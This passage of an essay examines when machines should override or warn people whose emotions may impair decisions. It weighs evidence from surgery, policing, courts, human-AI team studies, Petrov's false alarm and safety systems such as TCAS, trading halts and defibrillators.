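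More stress at the start of an operation was associated with fewer major complications over the next 30 days. The odds of a complication were 37% lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.98) after the researchers accounted for the patient's health, the type of operation, the time of day and differences between surgeons. Long stays in intensive care and deaths also appeared to be less common, but their confidence intervals just included no effect.

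Difficult operations probably make surgeons tense, and they also cause more complications, so any difficulty the researchers failed to adjust for should have made stress look harmful. It looked helpful instead, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But the interval nearly includes no effect, and a p-value of 0.04 on one of three outcomes would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three. Physiologists also dispute whether the heartbeat measure captures stress. A high reading in the first five minutes might mean that the surgeon was concentrating.

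A smaller study suggests the opposite. Peter Dupont Grantcharov and colleagues monitored one surgeon at Stanford for several weeks, recording his heart rate with a sensor shirt and his operations with video from inside the patients. Experts assessed the operations and found that he was up to 66% more likely to make an error when his heart rate was above normal, according to Columbia Magazine's *Can a Surgeon Be Too Stressed to Operate?* (2019). These were small errors that can cause bleeding, tears or burns.

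The results may not conflict. Grantcharov's team looked at stress during the operation, when a bleeding vessel could both raise the surgeon's pulse and make the next movement harder. The Lyon team looked at stress before much could have gone wrong. Grantcharov's study also followed only one surgeon and counted small slips, which do not always lead to complications. The Lyon study deserves more weight because it is larger and adjusts for other factors, though neither study shows that changing a surgeon's stress would change the outcome. If the Lyon association is real, a machine that interrupted surgeons whenever they were unusually tense at the first incision would mostly interrupt the safer operations.

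### Police and military

In 2012 Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues varied police officers' fear while keeping the task the same. They had 36 officers respond to suspects on video who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. In one condition a small cannon could fire plastic bullets back at the officers, and in the other the researchers switched it off. With the cannon on, officers were more inclined to shoot, shot surrendering suspects more often and aimed less accurately.

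The cannon added pain and threat without giving officers another suspect to watch or less time to act, so the experiment is much better evidence about fear than an accident file. The threat did not noticeably change where the officers looked, and Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers acted more on what they expected to see than on what was there. A device that only highlighted the suspect's hands might therefore do little good. However, every officer knew it was an exercise, and the videos contained none of the talking and manoeuvring that precede many real shootings.

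Training can reduce the harm. In a related 2011 experiment, Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans had one group of officers practise against opponents who fired back with soap cartridges, while another group practised on cardboard targets. Before training, both groups shot less accurately under threat. After training, threat no longer reduced the accuracy of the officers who had practised against opponents, and the benefit was still present four months later.

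The military evidence is less clear. Dismukes and colleagues describe wartime records showing that bomber navigators made the most mistakes in calculating wind when they were under enemy attack. They also describe an experiment in which trainee parachutists did worse at a simple tracking task shortly before a jump, while experienced parachutists did not. In another study, special-operations soldiers in a mock prison camp copied a complicated drawing 15 minutes after a harsh interrogation. They drew it piece by piece, as children do, and remembered it badly. Such exercises usually also involve hunger, lost sleep and exhaustion, so fear may not be the main cause. BRAIC's *New publication about the negative effects of acute stress on decision-making* reports that a Dutch team reviewed 44 articles on stress and decisions for use by the military, and that all of them concerned civilians or animals.

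The best-known military case involves the American cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off.

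The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. On this reading, an early report of a fighter led the crew to expect one, and they fitted what they saw to that expectation, much like the officers facing the cannon.

The equipment's design is another possible explanation. The displays showed altitude as a number without plainly marking whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings during a battle. Some later analysts also point out that the system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received correct information about the wrong plane. A calm crew might have made that mistake too. It is unclear from the records how much fear contributed,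 but the case shows that giving people under attack correct data may not be enough to correct their mistakes.

### Judges

Judges usually have time to think, so their sentencing is a test of whether emotion can harm decisions outside emergencies. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) compared juvenile court sentences in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team, again using betting odds to define the expected result. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after an unexpected loss. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games that were expected to be close.

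The sample covered about 8,200 sentences by 207 judges, according to Above the Law's *Football is a matter of life and limb in the South* (2016). ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* reports an average sentence of 513 days, counting custody and probation together, and an increase of about 35 days after an unexpected loss. The increase was 63 days when LSU had been ranked in the top ten. The effect was larger among judges who had attended LSU, which fits an emotional cause better than, say, a change in the kinds of cases in court that week. Fortune (2016) reports that Black defendants bore more of the increase than white defendants, although sentences did not otherwise differ by race in comparable cases.

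A football score is irrelevant to all of these cases, so it is unfair to give two similar defendants different sentences because of one, even though nobody can say what the right sentence was. The harm is therefore clearer here than in most of the gambling experiments.

The weak point is the small number of upsets. The commentary site FEE reports that there were only 14 in the whole period and that each added a total of 1,332 days to sentences. At 35 days per defendant, that is roughly 38 defendants per upset, or about 530 in all. Something else that coincided with a few of those 14 weeks could noticeably affect the average.

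The findings from courts and roads also differ on which losses matter. In Louisiana, unexpected losses affected judges' rulings but close ones did not, while in Florida, drivers sped up after close losses. The Florida data include only five unexpected losses in American football, too few to say much about them, and a judge ruling days later may react differently from a fan driving home within the hour. Even so, researchers who can choose among several kinds of loss are more likely to find one that appears to have an effect. Both results need repeating elsewhere, with the kind of loss chosen in advance.

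A more famous study of judges shows how the effects of an ordinary routine can be mistaken for those of a state of mind. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65% in each session, fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65% after a meal break. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

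Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. The court tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear mostly quick refusals at the end of a session. His simulations showed that this could produce a sizeable part of the drop with no change in the judges' mood or reasoning. Hunger or fatigue may still have some effect, but a court that installed a machine to detect hungry judges might be responding to a pattern caused by scheduling.

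### Testing for emotion in one's own setting

A designer can't assume that any of these results will apply to another job, so they need to run a test in that job. The test can be fairly small if it compares the right things.

1. Define a wrong decision before looking at anyone's emotional state. Have assessors judge each decision from what the person could have known at the time, without telling them how it turned out or how upset the person was.

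2. Collect decisions that went well along with those that went badly, and match them for difficulty, workload and time of day. Then compare how often upset people err with how often calm people err in similar cases. The share of failures that involved emotion is not a substitute.

3. Check the order of events on recordings. If the anger or the racing pulse regularly starts after the error, it may be useful as an alarm, but it did not cause the error.

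4. In a simulator, vary threat and workload separately. Run the task with light and heavy work, each with and without a threat that adds nothing to do, such as the police researchers' cannon. If errors rise with the work and barely change with the threat, emotion is the wrong target. Plan for enough trials, because detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 10% takes about 430 independent decisions in each condition. A smaller trial that finds no difference has not shown that emotion is harmless.

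5. Repeat the heavy, threatening condition with more time, with a clearer display or checklist, and with people who have practised under pressure. Dismukes and colleagues argue that designers wrongly assume a pilot in an emergency will think as well as one sitting safely on the ground, and that revised procedures, checklists and training could correct much of this. The evidence for such training is promising but thin. In one experiment they describe, beginners who practised a manoeuvre in a simulator with one foot in cold water, after brief advice on handling stress, later flew it more precisely in a real aircraft than beginners who had neither. No study they knew of had tried such training on experienced pilots.

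6. Price each remedy by the errors it prevents, including the new errors it causes. If ten extra seconds or a day of training removes most of the harm, a machine has to justify its cost on the errors that are left. Where nobody can supply the extra seconds, as with a pilot who has frozen close to the ground, training may still help, but the case for a machine is much stronger.

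## Would the machine decide better at that moment?

Before a machine steps in, its designers need to show that it decides better than the person on the same cases, with the data it would really have and in the seconds available. A pilot who freezes close to the ground is deciding badly, but software might do no better if the storm that frightened the crew also iced up its sensors. Designers can easily break these conditions by accident. For example, a program that beats doctors on complete patient records may be using test results that arrived after the doctors had to act.

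The designer can also combine the person and the machine, so a fair test compares each alone with both together. Researchers call it augmentation when the combination beats the person alone, and synergy when it beats whichever of the two does better alone. If a combination achieves augmentation but not synergy, the machine does better alone, and keeping the person involved reduces accuracy. There may still be other good reasons to involve the person, such as the law.

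### How well combinations do

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

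The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people alone and the machine alone by 0.46 where people were better than the machine, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 where the machine was better. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface and a machine that was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly and reached 69% with the machine's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and reached 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

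If the person and the machine made errors independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, and someone who always knew which to believe would reach those figures. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds a mathematical model around the same two conditions: how much the person's and the machine's errors overlap, and how well confidence tracks accuracy.

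A frightened person might become less accurate and lose the ability to tell good advice from bad, so advice that helped calm volunteers could fail in an emergency. We don't know whether it would, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not analyse stress as a factor. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) make a related complaint in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* about software that chooses which security alerts a person should review. The software usually accounts for the machine's confidence but assumes that the reviewer is always equally able to check. They propose estimating a submarine operator's workload from factors such as the vessel's depth and nearby traffic, but they have not yet tested whether this estimate predicts how well people review alerts.

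The type of task matters too. Combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, as they do in most emergencies. When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. A writer can leave the routine parts to the machine, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

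People working with newer AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. There was some reason to hope for improvement, because experiments published in 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis, and found much the same pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone.

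Dividing the work between person and machine was associated with better results on both measures. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. These are correlations across experiments that differed in many other ways. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

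Some recent combinations of people and AI have outperformed either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with advice from a language model did about 10% better than the better of the two alternatives, the model alone and people without it. The people without it still had recommendations from a conventional algorithm, so this gain came on top of existing machine help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind, because people and AI made different mistakes. A hospital can pool several opinions on a puzzling case, but a driver can't do so before a collision.

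Breast cancer screening is a calm setting where adding a machine has clearly helped. Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and the AI group had no more false alarms. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it is evidence of augmentation, not synergy. A radiologist can also return to an image later and find it unchanged.

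### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Comparing people with machines is harder outside the laboratory because the person's decision often determines which outcomes researchers can see. When a US judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, an algorithm may estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Researchers can find out what happened after a release, but if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, they can't learn whether the algorithm was right. Looking only at released defendants would bias the comparison, because judges choose whom to release.

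Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this in a large city where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. They took all the defendants below a given risk score, a group that strict judges release only in part and lenient judges release nearly in full. They estimated how the whole group would have behaved by tracking released defendants' behavior from strict to lenient judges and extending the trend to the point where everyone goes free. They repeated this for many risk scores, then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that no judge looked worse merely for being lenient. Without this method, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

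With it, they found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overruling the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose at random which recommendations to overrule. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than the rest, but seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

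The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases. Like the football losses in Louisiana, such an event has almost no bearing on the next defendant. The judges may have been afraid, angry or worried about blame, but nobody measured their feelings. A companion study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before they faced re-election. Misconduct changed little, so the extra reliance on the algorithm brought little benefit.

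These results favour the algorithm, but bail decisions suit algorithms unusually well. The law gives judges a single aim that researchers can measure, and the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. A nurse at the bedside or an officer at the scene can perceive much more that never reaches the software.

A machine that steps in creates the same gap in the evidence. Once a car has braked by itself, nobody can observe whether the driver would have braked in time.

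### Accurate alerts that changed little

A machine can also do better than people at part of a job without improving the final decision. In Copenhagen, software analysed emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the software. When it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the alert was either shown to the dispatcher or only recorded.

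The trial included 654 calls about real cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes on average to do so in both groups, even though the alerts typically appeared about 20 seconds earlier.

Across 169,049 calls, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But it also raised roughly six times as many false alarms, and fewer than one in five of its alerts was correct. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, it gave no reasons for its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues treat the dispatchers' response as a failure to comply, which training might fix. But the dispatchers may have learned how often the alerts were wrong and reasonably waited to hear more from the caller.

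Obeying every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests and to send 1,519 more ambulances as full cardiac responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That may be justified, depending on how many ambulances are free and who else needs one. Calling the software "better" therefore requires a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed arrest.

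The alerts may still have helped. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly seven points. Testing the software's accuracy alone could not have shown how dispatchers would respond to it.

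The 85.0% also leaves out the roughly one-quarter of calls during the trial that the software missed because of downtime. If those calls contained the usual share of arrests, the software caught fewer than two-thirds of all arrests. The software was a prototype, and a later version might have less downtime.

### Is a machine better because it feels nothing?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave more ethically in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He thinks people set a low standard. In a 2006 US Army survey, about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. Those who were very angry were nearly twice as likely to report this. Losing a member of their team was also associated with more violations. Fewer than half said they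 would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Most had received ethics training, so Arkin doubts that more training would be enough.

In Arkin's view, a robot need not have these weaknesses. Designers can leave out anger and fear. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, even if it is destroyed while waiting. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress notice only what fits their expectations. Arkin cites this as a partial cause of the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report any crimes they commit, and its presence might deter them.

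The point about self-protection is probably the strongest, because it doesn't require the robot to be clever. The Dutch police officers described earlier shot more surrendering suspects when a cannon could hit the officers themselves, and a robot would have had less reason to hurry. The advantage shrinks when delay would endanger someone else, such as a hostage or a nearby soldier. The Vincennes incident also partly supports Arkin's argument, since a program using the ship's own data would have detected that the airliner was climbing. But someone would still have had to write a program that could tell an airliner from a fighter.

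Most of Arkin's evidence concerns how badly people behave rather than whether robots would behave better. He acknowledges that robots cannot yet reliably tell fighters from civilians or apply the laws of war, and that it is too early to know if the project will succeed. Some of the killings he lists have little to do with emotion. Armies also kill civilians because commanders think it useful or give unclear orders, and a calm robot might carry those orders out. Emotion can also restrain people. Arkin cites a study of the Second World War in which only 15% of the soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy. If that figure is right, many soldiers may have been reluctant to kill, and a robot would have no such reluctance unless someone built it in.

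Other critics object on principle, so better accuracy would not answer their objection. *Robots and Respect* concludes that the moral case against autonomous weapons is weaker than some critics have claimed but still strong enough to support a ban.

Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in a rare emergency, a system without adequate rules for the conditions may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. In an electricity grid, one such failure can spread to other networks. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that people would handle the same event better. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that used cases unlike those in the AI's training data. On three challenging tasks, people working with the AI still did no better than the AI alone.

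A machine that feels nothing can still respond to people's feelings, because a language model's answer depends on how the user words the request, and frightened people word things differently. In 2023 Cheng Li and colleagues reported that adding emotional sentences to prompts, such as a remark that the task mattered to the user's career, improved several language models' scores. Those models are now old, but if emotional wording can improve an answer when the facts stay the same, it could also make one worse, and a designer should test for that.

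The best-known case of someone rightly distrusting a machine took place on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and the system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Petrov later told TIME that the satellites had reported the missiles with the highest degree of certainty, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm. Engineers later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

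Petrov was not calm. He told the Sun Journal that his legs went weak and that he was in a stupor until his sense of duty took over. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) quotes him as saying he knew he had to reach for the phone but couldn't move.

He still had specific reasons to doubt the alarm. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, had not confirmed a launch, but it could detect missiles only some minutes after they took off, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence at first. He told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50", in an interview the Los Angeles Times published as *Russian who ‘saved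 the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

Petrov's accounts differ on whether moral feeling played a part in his decision. He told TIME that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war, but he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

Petrov's case is a clear counterexample to the idea that a machine decides better because it feels nothing, since he was badly shaken but right when the satellite system was wrong. It is weaker evidence that people should always have the final say. A program could also have checked the size of the attack and waited for the radar, and if the United States had launched a small attack, Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real one. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that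 Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar in any case.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts Petrov with an analyst in a case that CNN reported in September 2026. The US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship because the analyst, using AI, had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Petrov had worked on the satellite system, knew its weaknesses and could compare its output with another sensor's, whereas a person who has only the machine's report has much less to go on.

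### Testing the machine before it acts

Testing should begin in a simulator, where researchers can simulate danger without exposing anyone to it. The people who will use the system should face the same cases calm and under realistic pressure, both alone and with the machine's help. The pressure should include a credible threat as well as extra work. The machine should also handle the cases alone, with the noise, delays and missing readings its sensors would produce in service, and its answers should count only if they arrive before the deadline. It passes only if it makes better decisions than people under pressure while working with such imperfect data.

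When the person and the machine decide the same cases, only those where exactly one of them is right help show which one decides better. If the machine alone is right in 10% of cases and the person alone in 5%, a test would need about 470 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Rare cases need a separate score. If they make up 1% of the test, failing all of them lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point. People who did not build the system should choose these cases and keep them secret from the developers. The cases should include a failed sensor, a convincing false alarm and an event that fits no category in the training data. For a language model, the cases should also present the same facts in calm, angry and terrified wording.

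The next step is a silent trial, in which the machine receives live data and researchers record its choices without showing them to the people making the decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that examined ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. The researchers measured accuracy by how often the model ranked a blocked kidney above an unblocked one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.90 on images from the original collection but 0.50 on new patients in the trial, because it labelled every kidney as blocked.

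The new patients were younger on average, but adjusting for age hardly helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to about 0.85, and the retrained model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. No child's treatment had depended on the faulty version.

The value of a silent trial depends on how well researchers check the machine's answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 of these trials and found no formal guidelines for running them. Far more studies reported technical scores than reported checking the machine's outputs against the patient's actual condition. This check is especially difficult in an emergency because the person's action changes the outcome. If a pilot pulls up in time, the recording can't show whether the machine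 would have done so more safely. Researchers can replay the moment in a simulator, or ask experts to judge both choices without telling them which was the machine's.

A silent trial predicts the effect of an override better than the effect of a warning. If the machine will override people, the choice it records is close to what would have happened had it been in control, at least until its first action changed the situation. A warning has an effect only if it persuades someone, which a silent trial can't test. In Copenhagen, the hidden alerts, which amounted to a silent trial, appeared as early as the visible ones, but showing alerts to dispatchers made no significant difference. *DEPLOYR* describes the effect of using a model, rather than its accuracy, as the ultimate test of hospital software. A warning system that passes its silent trial therefore still needs a live trial, in which researchers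 randomly assign who receives warnings and count the decisions that improve.

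## How far the machine should step in: from warning to taking control

If a machine decides better than a frightened person, it could show them a single fact, take over completely, or do something in between. The table lists seven interventions, from weakest to strongest.

| Intervention | What it costs | Time it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show information | One more thing to read, and no help to someone who isn't looking | Enough to read, think and act | The person can still reason, and several choices are sensible |
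| Warn | False alarms teach people to ignore it, and a loud one may startle them | Seconds to notice, work out the problem and respond | The person has missed something but would know what to do about it |
| Recommend or order an action | People stop working out the answer, and may follow bad advice | A few seconds to respond | The machine can find the right action, and the person can carry it out but has no time to analyse |
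| Impose a delay or ask for confirmation | Everyone waits, including people who were right | As long as the delay lasts | Haste or a passing emotion causes the error, and waiting does little harm |
| Restrict the options | Blocks the rare case where the forbidden option was right | Almost none, because designers set the limit beforehand | One option is nearly always wrong in conditions the machine can recognise |
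| Act unless vetoed | An unwanted action if the person misses the chance to cancel | Enough for a capable person to cancel | The person may be unable to act, but the machine can't be sure |
| Act at once | Nobody can catch an error before it takes effect | Almost none | A person could not react in time, and an unnecessary action would do little harm |

Many real systems combine several of these. A car may sound a warning, wait a moment, and then brake.

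### Flagging a decision or giving the answer

Chess is well suited to comparing warnings with recommendations because a computer can find the best move and grade every move that follows. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 players, including 36 titled masters, from 55 countries. In some games, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important but suggested no move. The players also played games without help.

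Both kinds of help were better than none. Revealing the move improved that move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One player admitted becoming lazy and trusting the software without calculating. Flagging that the moment mattered improved the immediate move by less, but players also played better afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move from the flag alone, while weaker players got less from it.

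So a recommendation may do harm that only appears in later decisions. That matters a great deal to a crew that has to manage a damaged aircraft for the next half hour, but hardly at all if the emergency consists of one decision, such as which way to turn to avoid a collision. However, the experiment was not designed to frighten anyone, and a flag helps only a person who can then think hard. Since stress weakens working memory, a frightened expert might respond to a flag more like a novice. The INSEAD researchers also recommend giving the answer when time is short or the person has little mental capacity to spare, provided the answer is reliable.

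Designers of control-room software have tried to avoid this drawback by keeping operators involved. The GridOptions tool described earlier presents evidence on several options instead of giving one answer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for electricity grids that would alert operators in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low, so that they have time to understand the problem before they have to solve it.

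A flag or an answer may not be enough for an angry driver, so some researchers have tried to change the anger. In 2005 Clifford Nass and colleagues showed 40 people films that left them happy or upset, then had them drive a simulator while a recorded voice talked to them. Upset drivers had fewer accidents when the voice was subdued than when it was energetic, while happy drivers did better with the energetic voice. In 2019 Michael Braun and colleagues tested coloured lighting, a written notice, an ordinary voice assistant and an empathetic one on 60 drivers they had made angry or sad. The empathetic assistant improved the drivers' mood most and they liked it best, though some resented being looked after by a car.

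These are small simulator studies, and neither shows that calming drivers prevents crashes on real roads. Braun's main result is about how people felt, which is a poor substitute for how they drove. Nass's result does involve accidents, and it implies that a cheerful voice may be the wrong one for an upset driver.

### An order that pilots must follow

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots orders but leaves them to fly the aircraft. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until their closest approach. Pilots first hear a warning about the other aircraft. If the danger persists, they hear an order such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet. They should begin to respond within about five seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one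 crew climbs and the other descends.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report sponsored by the FAA, points out that a system like this has to wait as long as it can. Earlier orders would disturb many flights that were never going to collide. But waiting leaves the crew almost no time to question the order.

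On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, was on a collision course with a DHL cargo jet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller. The cargo jet's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

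German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether to obey TCAS or the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight procedures, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

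The rule is needed because the two crews' orders work only as a pair. If one crew makes its own choice, the planes can collide even when the other crew responds correctly. This holds even if pilots judge well under pressure. Any system that gives orders to several people at once needs a rule like this before the first emergency. Airbus has since gone further and offered an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre by itself.

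### Making people wait

Stock exchanges impose delays on all traders at once. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. If it falls 20%, the market closes until the next day. The pause is meant to give traders who are selling in panic time to look for information and reconsider.

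A five-second pause seems to have worked during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted trading in a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract. US regulators later reported that prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a frightened person to calm down, so the pause probably helped by letting buyers return and interrupting the trading programs.

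China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading under the new rule and again three days later, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. One likely cause is what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, pushing prices towards the limit. The small gap between 5% and 7% probably made this worse.

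The longer US halts took effect on four days in March 2020. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without them, and shares were also falling because of real news about the pandemic, so the general evidence on trading halts is mixed. Designers should not assume that a delay is harmless, because people who see it coming may rush to act before it starts. This is less likely with the waiting period for buying a gun, because a buyer usually cannot get the gun before the wait begins.

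### Refusing the wrong option

A public defibrillator gives its user almost no say in whether to shock a patient. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart's electrical rhythm for several seconds. If it detects ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, or certain very fast rhythms, it charges and tells the bystander to press a button. Otherwise the button does nothing, so the bystander can withhold a shock the device advises but can't give one it hasn't advised. Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves after telling people to stand clear.

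The restriction makes sense because a bystander can't read a heart rhythm, and a shock could stop a heart that was beating normally. The American Heart Association's performance goals also put more weight on avoiding unnecessary shocks. Under these goals, devices should recognise more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation, but withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms.

In a North American trial published in 2004, researchers randomly assigned 993 places, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, to have volunteers trained in chest compressions alone or in both compressions and using a defibrillator. Thirty people who had cardiac arrests in the places with defibrillators survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 in the others, and no one received an inappropriate shock. The defibrillator's instructions are simple enough for a child to follow. In a 1999 test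 on a dummy, 15 untrained eleven- and twelve-year-olds took about 90 seconds to deliver a shock, compared with 67 seconds for ambulance staff.

The Copenhagen software described earlier also dealt with cardiac arrest, but it changed little. Dispatchers had to weigh its alerts, most of which were false, against what they were hearing. A defibrillator measures the heart directly, and its user does not have to judge whether it is right. The better sensor probably matters at least as much as the stronger intervention, and making a system's advice compulsory will not produce the same result if its sensor is poor.

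### Braking when the driver doesn't

Emergency braking lets us directly compare warning a person with acting for them. A car's radar or camera measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is shrinking. If the gap is 30 metres and shrinking by 15 metres a second, a collision is two seconds away. The car typically warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond. In most designs the driver can still cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator.

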